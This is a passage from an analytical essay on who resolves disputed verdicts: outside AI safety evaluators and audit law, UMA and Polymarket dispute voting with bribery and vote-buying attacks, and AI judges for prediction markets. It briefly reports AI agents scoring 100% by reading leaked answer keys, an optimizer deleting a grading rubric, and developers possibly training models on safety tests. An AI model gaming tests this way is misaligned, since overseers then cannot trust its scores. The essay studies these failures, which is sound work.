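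Competitors have the opposite incentive to a hired evaluator, because they may gain when a model fails. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models in the tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse to a worrying degree. The praise for o3 went against Anthropic's commercial interest, so it is more credible than the criticism.

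Rivals have expertise that other outsiders lack and a strong incentive to look for flaws. But the two companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave both a reason to be gentle. A reader can't tell from one friendly exchange whether these incentives cancelled out. Rivals also can't inspect each other's most secret systems without exposing trade secrets, so evaluation by rivals works better for testing finished models than for auditing whole companies.

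### What the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies of the same size as California's SB 53 does. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety requirements.

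Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe how the auditor managed them. The lead auditor must sign it. (*Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence that signatures improve financial audits.)

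These terms ban the most blatant bribes but still let the developer appoint the auditor. The Act's audit provisions do not limit the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client, and they do not require auditor rotation or a cooling-off period for staff. A developer could pay a flat fee each year, as the law requires, and still replace an auditor it found too strict.

The audit is also limited in scope. The developer still writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following that framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. These provisions don't require the auditor to measure independently how dangerous a model is, so a developer with a lenient threshold could pass without deceiving anyone.

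The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can redact what the public sees. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the copy. It must describe and justify what it removes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The state therefore has no clear way to check the redactions.

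The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code makes exceptions, for example if a company has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The commitment covers tests of the models themselves, which the Illinois audit does not require, but in both cases the company appoints its evaluator.

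Other American laws create a profession of evaluators without requiring companies to use them. California's SB 813, a law of September 2026, lets evaluators seek official designation from the state. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five approved evaluators, and a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also increases the reward for getting a false pass.

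Congress is considering stronger measures. The FRONTIER AI Act would require evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might encourage evaluators to publish criticism, but it also lowers the penalty for passing a developer carelessly.

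The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the developer, and a law could give them access without the developer's invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to host independent evaluators, but they could withdraw that promise more easily than they could avoid a legal requirement.

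### The evaluators' own interests

Evaluators gain when the law requires evaluation. In *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, the evaluation company Forum AI calls for assessors "with no financial stake in the outcome", a requirement that would create customers for companies like Forum AI. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people who work at METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. People from METR, AVERI and the research lab Transluce helped write AEF-1, so evaluators helped draft the standard for their own independence, much as developers draft their own thresholds.

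Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation to cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it, which would create a far larger market for evaluations. Chowdhury, one of the four, works for an evaluation company. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but a legislator deciding how many audits the public needs should probably ask someone who doesn't sell them.

The advocates' best answer is that an evaluator can benefit from an audit taking place without having a stake in its result, as long as its fee and next assignment don't depend on the verdict. But alarming results may increase demand for evaluation generally, so Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures and would stop them from selling advice on how to fix those failures.

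An evaluator's beliefs are harder to regulate than its fees. Evaluators and developers' employees often share friends, professional networks and opinions about which risks matter. An evaluator who has spent years warning about AI may read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, while one who hopes to join a leading lab may read it as reassuring. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good method for handling political and ideological conflicts. For now, they propose that evaluators record their questions and methods before testing and document the evidence for each conclusion, so that a reviewer with different views can retrace the work.

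Auditors also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit any one evaluator's power. In their plan, an evaluator supplies evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to act on it. The evaluator would then often not be the resolver. Unless a regulator steps in, the developer would still decide whether to release the model, but someone else's findings would be on the record.

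## The case for open disputes with money at risk

Every way of appointing an evaluator leaves somebody with an interest in the outcome, so supporters of open disputes conclude that looking for a neutral one is a waste of time. They would let people with money at risk propose an answer, let anyone challenge it, and set payments so that honesty earns more than lying.

*The Economics of Truth* (2025), from the project behind the UMA token, argues that "people can be trusted if the price is right". It reports that 98.6% of requests settle without a dispute, and infers that honesty is the most profitable strategy. The figure isn't enough to support that conclusion, because some undisputed answers may never have been checked, and most questions give people little reason to lie. But it does show that the vote, the slow and expensive part of the system, is rarely necessary, which is a practical advantage.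 Another advantage is that objectors need no invitation. Anyone with the money for a bond can hold up a verdict on Polymarket, whereas METR could review Anthropic's private evidence only because Anthropic let it.

### One question from proposal to payout

UMA's guide to checking answers works through a Polymarket question about the 2023 French Open final. The market would pay out on "Djokovic" if Novak Djokovic won and on "Ruud" if Casper Ruud did. Djokovic won. Suppose a trader holding Ruud shares now tries to settle the market for Ruud.

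Someone first has to propose an outcome and deposit a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*. If nobody objects, the proposer gets the bond back with a $2 reward, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. If others catch every mistake, proposing is profitable only for people who are wrong less than once in 376 attempts. But $750 is little to risk for a trader with $20,000 at stake on Ruud.

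Only whitelisted parties can now propose how a Polymarket market should resolve. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes the change and the complaint that it centralises the system. Some critics thought clearer market rules would have done more good. Risk Labs, the foundation that established UMA, keeps the whitelist. To qualify, a proposer needs at least five Polymarket proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. The Ruud trader would therefore have to meet these requirements or find someone on the list to make the proposal.

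After the proposal, other people have two hours to object. If nobody does, every Ruud share pays $1 and every Djokovic share becomes worthless, whatever happened on court.

A disputer has to match the $750 bond. The first dispute opens a fresh round with the same question, so that a malicious or mistaken objection can't hold up the market for days. An honest proposer can then answer "Djokovic", and the market may settle two hours later. The security firm OpenZeppelin, which audited new contracts for the system in July 2026, explains that UMA voters still rule on the abandoned proposal but that their ruling doesn't affect the market. The market waits for the voters only if someone also disputes the replacement.

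Before that vote, people argue their case on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours. UMA warns voters that some commenters may be trying to sway the vote for their own profit.

The vote takes two days. On the first day, each voter submits a scrambled code that fixes their choice without revealing it. On the second day, voters reveal their choices, and the software weights each one by the number of tokens the voter has staked. UMA's *FAQs* give two conditions for a result: voters must cast at least 5 million tokens, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Until May 2025, a simple majority was enough. Voters can also answer that the proposal came too early, or that nobody can determine the outcome, in which case each share pays 50 cents.

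The winner of the dispute gets their bond back plus $375, half of the loser's bond. UMA keeps the other half, because otherwise a liar about to be caught could dispute their own proposal and recover everything. A disputer who risks $750 to win $375 needs to be at least two-thirds sure of winning. Someone who holds Djokovic shares has a much stronger reason to object, since a false verdict would make those shares worthless.

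Voters who backed a losing answer or didn't vote lose 0.1% of their stake, which is shared among those who backed the winning one. This slashing is mild compared with the return from staking, which is about 17% a year in new tokens. A voter could be wrong roughly 150 times in a year and still end up with as many tokens as at the start. UMA relies mainly on the threat of a fall in the token's price, and makes voters wait seven days to withdraw their stake so that they can't sell before a collapse.

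The whole process takes four to six days and is less open than its advocates suggest. Polymarket can add context to a question's rules after trading has begun, but it cannot change their basic intent. OpenZeppelin's audit assumes that the system's privileged operators are honest, and it mentions a way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to resolve a market directly.

### Why voters might tell the truth

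UMA voters earn their reward by matching the other voters, whose choices they can't see, and no authority tells them the right answer. The argument that this produces truth relies on Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people must give the same answer without talking to each other, each looks for the answer the other is most likely to pick. When the question is who won a tennis match, the obvious choice is the actual winner. Lies are harder to coordinate on because there are many possible lies and only one true answer.

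Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a data feed built on this idea in *SchellingCoin* (2014). Secret voting matters to the argument because voters who could see the early votes would copy them.

The weakness is that voters are paid for agreeing with each other. A voter who expects the others to say "Ruud" does best by saying "Ruud" too. *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the face they think the other judges will pick. Voters may be afraid to tell the truth if they know a large holder favours a false answer.

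UMA's own rules suggest that penalizing minority voters discourages honest dissent. When token holders vote on how to run UMA, the system doesn't slash those in the minority, which UMA says lets them vote according to their personal opinions. The penalty does apply to votes on disputed questions, so a voter with an unusual opinion has a financial reason to hide it.

Nobody can tell from the votes alone that something has gone wrong. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares two cases. In the first, the truth is B, and 80% of voters honestly say so while 20% have taken bribes to say A. In the second, the truth is A, but 80% of voters have taken bribes to say B. The software records the same result both times and slashes the 20% in the minority, who are lying in the first case but honest in the second.

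The convergence argument is therefore most convincing for facts that everyone can check. It is weaker for questions such as whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, where honest voters may disagree and have to guess what the others will think.

### A bribe that costs nothing

A briber can exploit the reward for agreement. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits the idea to the researcher Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer to a question is "No", and each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants "Yes" promises to pay $11 to everyone who votes "Yes", but only if "No" wins.

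| | You vote "No" (true) | You vote "Yes" (false), without the promise | You vote "Yes" (false), with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "No" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote "Yes" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the promise, a voter does best by matching the others. The promise makes "Yes" what economists call a dominant choice, meaning that it pays more whatever the others do. A "Yes" vote earns $11 rather than $10 if the others vote "No", and $10 rather than nothing if they vote "Yes". If every voter chooses the higher payment, "Yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing.

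The attack is free only if it works. If 500 of 1,001 voters accept the offer and "No" still wins, the attacker owes $5,500. Voters must also believe that the attacker would pay. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it automatically, can assure them. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) built working contracts for bribing the validators who confirm Ethereum's transactions, so it is practical to make such promises credible.

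The most useful defence Buterin considers comes from the prediction-market designer Paul Sztorc. Voters put down a large deposit, and the minority loses more of it the closer the vote is, and all of it at nearly 50–50. The attacker must then promise voters more than the whole deposit, which requires far more capital, although a successful attack still costs nothing.

UMA's penalties offer little protection by this measure. At the May 2026 price of $0.51, 10,000 staked tokens are worth $5,100. If the true answer wins with exactly 65% of the stake and everyone else loses 0.1% of theirs, a voter with that stake gains about 5 tokens by voting honestly and loses 10 by voting falsely. The difference is about $8, so a promise of $9 would make the false vote more attractive.

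The prospect of losing $5,100 if the token collapses is supposed to deter the same voter from doing this, but one small voter hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. If it does succeed, the voter loses the $5,100 however they voted, whereas the $9 depends on their own vote. UMA's *Known Issues* works through a version of this game and finds that an attacker could succeed by promising a little over twice the normal reward. UMA answers that token holders would vote to raise the reward above any bribe, but they would have to hear about the bribe in time, and the attacker could raise the offer too.

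In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman finds the same problem among the miners who secure some blockchains. When many small miners share the power, each bears little of the damage from an attack, so the bribes can be smaller than the miners' expected losses would suggest. Someone with a fifth of all UMA tokens has much more reason to refuse a bribe, because that vote might decide the outcome and the loss would be large. Spreading votes widely therefore makes voters cheaper to bribe, but concentrating them lets a few people settle a question among themselves.

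Even so, bribery may not happen. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has survived despite having the same flaw in theory, perhaps because enough people act honestly that no attacker can be sure of winning.

### The price of a verdict

An attacker could also buy the votes outright. UMA's security condition is that corrupting the vote must cost more than it earns the attacker. The attacker's loss on the tokens replaces the expected penalty in the incentive formula.

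Under UMA's rules, an attack requires 65% of *staked* tokens. UMA uses a higher bar, 65% of all tokens, when it argues that an attack would be too expensive. In May 2026 the token traded at $0.51 and all tokens together were worth about $46 million, which implies a supply of about 90 million. Buying 65% of them would take 59 million tokens and cost about $30 million. But holders don't have to stake, and many don't. The system pays stakers up to 0.18 tokens a second, or 5.7 million a year. If that is a yield of about 17%, holders have staked very roughly 30 million tokens.

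| How the attacker reaches 65% | Tokens needed | Cost in May, at $0.51 | Cost in August, at $0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 65% of all tokens | 59 million | $30 million | $19 million |
| Buys unstaked tokens and stakes them alongside the existing 30 million | 56 million | $28 million | $18 million |
| Buys out existing stakers | 19.5 million | $10 million | $6 million |

*UMA (UMA) Price Reaches $0.33* (Walen, 2026) gives the August price. The cost of breaking the protection had fallen by about a third in three months, without any change in the rules.

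These sums assume that the attacker buys at the market price and ends up with worthless tokens, and neither is likely to be quite true. Walen reports that traders exchanged about $2.66 million of UMA a day in August, or 8 million tokens, so an order for 59 million would equal a week's trading and push the price up sharply. If the attacker paid twice the May price on average, the $30 million would become $60 million. But UMA concedes that an attacker could probably sell the tokens for something afterwards, and if they kept half their value, the net cost would halve. Someone who already holds a large stake needs to buy less, and a few large holders already have enough votes between them.

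The 65% threshold makes a false verdict more expensive to force, but it also makes a true one cheaper to block. Anyone with just over 35% of the staked tokens, about 10.5 million, can stop any answer from passing. At the May price, those tokens cost $5.4 million.

The other side of the condition is the profit. Press reports tend to give a very large figure for a disputed market, as in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). If such a figure counts trading volume, it overstates what an attacker could win, because the same share can change hands many times. A "Yes" share that traders sell ten times at 50 cents adds $5 to the volume, but only $1 depends on the verdict.

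The attacker's profit is what the winning shares pay, minus what they cost. Suppose the false answer trades at 10 cents and the attacker buys 15 million shares at that price. The shares cost $1.5 million and pay $15 million after a corrupt vote, for a profit of $13.5 million. That would justify spending $10 million to buy out existing stakers, but not $28 million to outvote them. In practice, the attacker would struggle to buy that many shares without driving up the price.

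However, the same tokens decide every dispute, so an attacker who controls the vote can corrupt several markets at once. UMA's description of its economic guarantees therefore adds up the possible profit from every contract that relies on the vote. This total can't include contracts that use UMA's answers without registering, such as a private side bet on how a Polymarket question resolves. In the version of the system described there, token holders had to monitor the balance between cost and profit by hand.

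A successful attack could also lower the token's price, which, as Rahman and colleagues note, would make another attack cheaper. The condition is therefore weakest just after it has failed.

### Forks and random juries

Both the bribe and the purchase work because nobody can overrule the winning vote. Augur, an earlier prediction market, lets its users do so. Each challenge to a result requires a larger bond than the one before, and if the bonds grow large enough, the system splits into a separate version, or fork, for each answer. Holders of Augur's token must move their tokens to one version and can't move them back.

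Buterin argues that forks can make liars lose money even when they win the vote. Suppose most voters falsely report that Ruud won the French Open, and the system splits into two versions, one for each answer. Liars would hold most of the tokens in the false version. Nobody would want to ask them another question, so those tokens would lose their value, while tokens in the honest version would keep theirs. A program with no information about tennis could then choose the honest version by comparing the two prices.

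In Buterin's fullest design, a voter can raise an alarm by depositing 50 times the normal reward. With a normal reward of $10, the voter gains $550 if the majority was false and loses $600 if it was true. Buterin shows that if users reliably abandon the false version, voting honestly becomes the only stable strategy. The design still depends on people outside the vote who can recognise the truth. It can also be used only rarely, because users won't research every disputed question to decide which version to join.

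Forking is also limited because a system can copy its own token but not the dollars people have bet, so someone still has to decide which version pays out those dollars. Buterin accepts that a system that forks can't directly control another system's assets.

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws a few jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and those who have staked more are more likely to be drawn. Jurors who disagree with the majority lose some of their stake, as in UMA. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

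The lottery makes it hard for a minority to control a verdict. An attacker with 30% of the stake has about a 22% chance of a majority on a jury of three, 13% on a jury of seven and 5% on a jury of fifteen. Each appeal therefore lowers the attacker's chances and raises the cost. For an attacker with 60% of the stake, however, larger juries make a false verdict more likely.

Random selection also stops an attacker from approaching particular jurors before the draw. It doesn't stop a public promise like the one Miller devised, which applies to whoever gets picked. A small jury does have time to study a case, and Rahman and colleagues suggest drawing voters by subject expertise, which isn't possible when all token holders vote.

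### What a disputable safety claim would need

A developer could in principle post a bond behind a claim in its system card and invite challenges. The claim would have to be specific enough for a challenger to disprove it if it were false, such as "given these prompts and tools, the model passes this test in no more than 15 of 100 attempts." A claim that the model "cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist" would be too vague, because people could disagree indefinitely about what counts as replacing one. But the public would learn less about the danger from the narrower claim, and the developer would still choose which claims to make.

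Challengers would also need evidence. UMA limits itself to questions with public evidence that voters can check independently. Anthropic's weapons tests don't meet that condition because most use a version of the model without safeguards. Claims about how often a public model helps with fraud or gives dangerous medical advice would be easier to dispute because anyone can repeat the test.

Repeating it costs money, though. Suppose a challenge costs about $300,000, like the cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the winner receives half of the loser's bond. A challenger who is 90% sure of winning can expect to gain 35% of the bond (0.9 × 50% − 0.1 × 100%). For that gain to cover the cost of the work, the bond would have to be about $860,000, and the challenger would have to post the same amount. Few university laboratories could afford that, while a company with $500 million in revenue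 easily could. On Polymarket, traders on the losing side can protect their own money by disputing a result, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm hold no shares that pay out if they expose it.

The challenge window would also have to be longer, because repeating a safety test may take weeks. UMA recommends a window of more than two hours when large sums are at stake and a delay does little harm, but AI developers regard delay as very harmful.

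Finally, somebody has to decide who won. A fork can't settle the dispute, because a company can't both release a model and withhold it. Token holders could vote, but their votes would reflect their wealth, and on a technical question they might mostly guess each other's opinions. UMA's main deterrent, the fall in the token's price after a false verdict, would also disappear, because a false verdict about a dangerous capability may never come to light. The final judge would probably have to be a court, a regulator or a panel of experts with no shares in the developer, which is the kind of neutral judge that open disputes were meant to make unnecessary.

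## The case for fixed rules and machine judges

Software owns no tokens or shares, so it is a candidate for the neutral judge that open disputes still need. Its supporters see discretion as the problem, because an interest can bias a verdict only where the resolver has a choice to make. They would set the criteria before anyone knows which answer will pay, and have a machine apply them.

The political economist Andrew Hall proposes using language models to settle prediction markets in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Whoever creates a market would choose a particular version of a model, its prompt and the sources it may consult, and would record these choices on a blockchain. Traders could inspect the choices and stay away if they disliked them. When the market ended, the model's answer would decide who got paid. Hall's main argument is that the model "has no financial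 stake in the outcome" and that nobody can bribe it. It would make mistakes, but Hall thinks traders can accept predictable mistakes because they can allow for them in the price.

A judge's predictable mistakes are more dangerous in a safety test than in a trade, where people can protect themselves by declining the deal. A developer that knows the judge's blind spots can build a model that passes, and the people the model might harm can't protect themselves that way.

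### How much discretion remains

An executable test leaves the least to judgement. It is a program that returns a pass or a fail, for example by checking whether code produces the right output. Nobody has to interpret the result, so the discretion lies in writing the test. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, draws on months of running AI systems that review contracts and code, and argues that mechanical checks should outrank a model's opinion. In Wahi's system, a model can't approve anything that a mechanical check has rejected. Mechanical scores can still mislead. Some AI agents scored 100% by reading answer keys left in their environment, when their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi responded by sealing off the environment and adding test cases that no agent could pass honestly, so that a perfect score would expose cheating.

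Many tests return a score, so somebody has to set a pass mark. Pre-registration means setting it before the results come in, so that whoever judges the result can't move it afterwards. Under a binding pass mark, Anthropic could not have classed its manipulation result as inconclusive, but it would have had to accept the verdict even if the test really was out of date.

A precise pass mark can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks compares the words a system extracts from a contract with the words a human reviewer flagged. The system passes if at least half of all the different words in the two selections appear in both. Suppose the reviewer flagged a passage of 20 different words and the system quoted only the 9 that matter. The overlap is 9/20, or 45%, so the system fails, though a lawyer might prefer its answer.

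No program can score some kinds of work, such as a legal explanation. A rubric, which is a written list of what to look for, narrows the grader's choices but still needs interpretation. Wahi spent six rounds rewriting the rubric for a model that rated code, hoping to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The improvement levelled off, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the model produced its output. (Another model had supplied most of the reference ratings, for 39 of the 54 sets of code, after calibration against human experts.)

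If a model applies the rubric, it can come from a different model family than the system under test, since model judges tend to favour their own output. A panel has several models vote, so that one model's quirks don't decide the result. But designing a panel involves more choices than writing an executable test, including which models to use, how to count their votes and what to do when they disagree.

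### Machine judges on disputed bets

The 259 disputed Polymarket questions are a natural test of Hall's idea. Wen and colleagues told five models to search only for information available before each decision, asked each one every question three times, and took its majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the official outcome on 232 questions (89.58%). Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, and the two OpenAI models matched it on 78% and 71%.

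The official outcomes were also the answer key, so DeepSeek's 27 disagreements with them could be its own mistakes or the voters'. Suppose each of the 259 questions had only two possible answers, and voters got 20 wrong. If DeepSeek got all 20 right, it made just 7 mistakes and was 97% accurate, better than the voters' 92%. If it repeated all 20 errors, it made 47 mistakes and was 82% accurate, with the same 27 disagreements.

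Some of the outcomes may not reflect a vote, because the sample includes any resolved market with at least one dispute, even one that settled on an unchallenged second proposal. The models could also have read public arguments about a dispute, some by traders with money at stake, so they may have agreed with the voters partly because both read the same commentary.

Wahi describes a system in which a fault reversed some decisions by human contract reviewers. The program that was improving the system's instructions used the reversed decisions as its answer key and deleted correct compliance rules to match them.

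Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a market's rules whether someone would dispute it. They gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57%. DeepSeek reached 54%, while Qwen Max and GPT-4o fell below chance, at 47% and 40%. Even the best model would be little use for flagging disputes in advance. Polymarket had listed about 140,000 events by October 2025, and at the same error rates the model would correctly flag 190 of the 558 disputed ones but wrongly flag roughly 28,000 others.

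The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation, and that wording is not decisive. If so, better drafting would prevent fewer disputes than one might hope. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o's score of 40% over 1,098 events is too far below chance to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would give 60%, which beats every model in the test. So the rules probably do contain some signal, which GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way round. Perhaps people write the most careful rules for the questions most likely to cause trouble. Careful wording may also help voters reach the right answer once a dispute has started, which the experiment didn't test.

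### Panels that err together

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether a panel does better than a single judge. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All three received the same web sources, up to ten per question. Kota scored their answers against Kalshi's own rulings, so the reference answers again came from a resolver.

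The best single model got 82.42% right. A vote weighted by each model's confidence got 83.43%, a gain of about 12 questions. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But Meta's model was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek's was wrong. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was "Yes". The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, and all three models identified this, but they all answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

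The panel was more useful for showing which verdicts to distrust. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota suggests letting the panel settle the confident, unanimous cases and sending the rest to people. A human resolver would then again decide the harder half of the questions, where a stake in the outcome could most easily bias the decision.

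Accuracy fell to about 76% in a version where the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models talking others out of correct answers, but the study's figures don't support that explanation. During the debate, 45 answers changed for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't account for a drop of almost seven points. When all three models agreed before the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the version without debate. So most of the drop came before the models read each other's answers. The two versions used different prompts, which may be the cause.

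### Who chooses the judge

If changing the prompt can lower accuracy by several points, whoever writes the prompt has considerable power over the verdict. Hall accepts that people would still decide which models to trust and when to replace them, and wants those people to set general rules instead of judging individual cases. This is an improvement when the people who set the rules don't know whom the rules will favour. Someone who picks a judge before a market opens may not know which side they will later want to win. But an AI developer that picks its tests, pass marks and judges a year in advance already knows it will want to pass.

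Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges could fix prediction markets only if their decisions are reproducible. In the test by Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek gave the same answer all three times on 88% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 64%. An operator who could privately rerun a model until it gave the answer they wanted would still have plenty of discretion over the outcome.

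Fixed rules can also go wrong when nobody cheats and every component works as specified. In an early version of Wahi's system, a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the rubric. The model then produced text that the scoring software couldn't read, so the software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the rewrite.

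### Changing the facts instead of the verdict

A mechanical rule is only as trustworthy as the data it uses. Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that relied on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the result. In another market, traders bet on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the result depended on a government website that nobody updated until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets.

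Someone also has to choose the data source. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi will settle some weather markets on data from The Weather Company, which will in turn show Kalshi's probabilities in its app. Neither company has much influence over the weather, but a commercial partner of the exchange will supply the data that decides these bets.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract provides the best evidence of what can go wrong. It pays $1 to holders of "Up" if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and to holders of "Down" otherwise. Nobody votes on the outcome. When trading began in February 2026, software compared two prices from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders bought the contract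 and then moved the price of Bitcoin.

This can be profitable because the contract pays all or nothing. Suppose "Up" looks likely to lose and a trader buys 20,000 contracts at 10 cents each, for $2,000. In the last few seconds, the trader buys $2 million of Bitcoin to lift the price, and later resells it at a loss of 0.05%, or $1,000. The contracts pay $20,000 if the price ends above its starting point; otherwise the trader loses $3,000. Ignoring fees, the plan makes money on average if it works more than 15% of the time.

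After the launch, one-sided trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. The rise was much larger when the bet was close. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should last.

The researchers then looked at the 10% of periods with the heaviest late trading relative to the rest of the period. When this trading ran against a side whose price implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other periods. Some of that gap would exist without manipulation, since a burst of honest selling also lowers the price. It is harder to explain innocently why the late trading began when the contract was introduced, clustered around close bets and moved the price only briefly.

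About 243,000 wallets traded the contract in the first two months. Just 821 of them made $8.2 million in the periods of heavy late trading and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same heavy periods. (The researchers identified the 821 partly by their profits, so some may simply have been lucky.)

Chainlink's use of many exchanges gave little protection. Traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges quickly close those gaps, so pushing the price on Binance soon moved the combined price. Kota's panel had a similar weakness, because adding more judges helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

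In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. If a trader raises Bitcoin's price by $60 for the last ten seconds, the average rises by only $10. Dai and colleagues compared equal periods before and after the change:

| | Single price (20 May to 6 August) | 60-second average (14 August to 31 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in late trading since before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
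| How often a side with at least a 90% chance lost when heavy late trading ran against it | 27% | 2.5% |
| How often such a side lost in other periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profits in heavy periods of the 921 wallets identified as manipulators before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Lucky wallets would also have earned less the second time, and only 323 of the 921 kept trading. The loss rates are therefore better evidence than the profits, and they suggest that the new rule largely ended the manipulation. A longer contract helped too, as late trading rose by only about 7% around the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, even when it settled on a single price.

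These results support fixed rules in one respect, because a single change protected every later bet. But people had to find the flaw and change the rule. The researchers posted their study on 30 June, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the new rule on 30 July. The researchers could trace the profits because every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain.

A developer can similarly distort a fixed safety test by training a model on it. The score would be real, just as the rise in Bitcoin's price was real, but it would no longer measure what the test's author intended. Outsiders would have no public record to help them detect this, and often only the developer could rewrite the test.

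## Do model judges favour themselves?

A model judge may favour its own work even though it has no financial stake. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference.

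A model that favours its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's 50% of the time. Three other models, whose combined verdict the researchers treated as correct, picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it picked them more often than Llama did.

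### Separating bias from confusion

Self-preference is illegitimate when a judge prefers its own answer even though the other is better. To measure this, researchers can take questions that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and record how often the judge votes for its own answer, which a competent, unbiased judge would never do.

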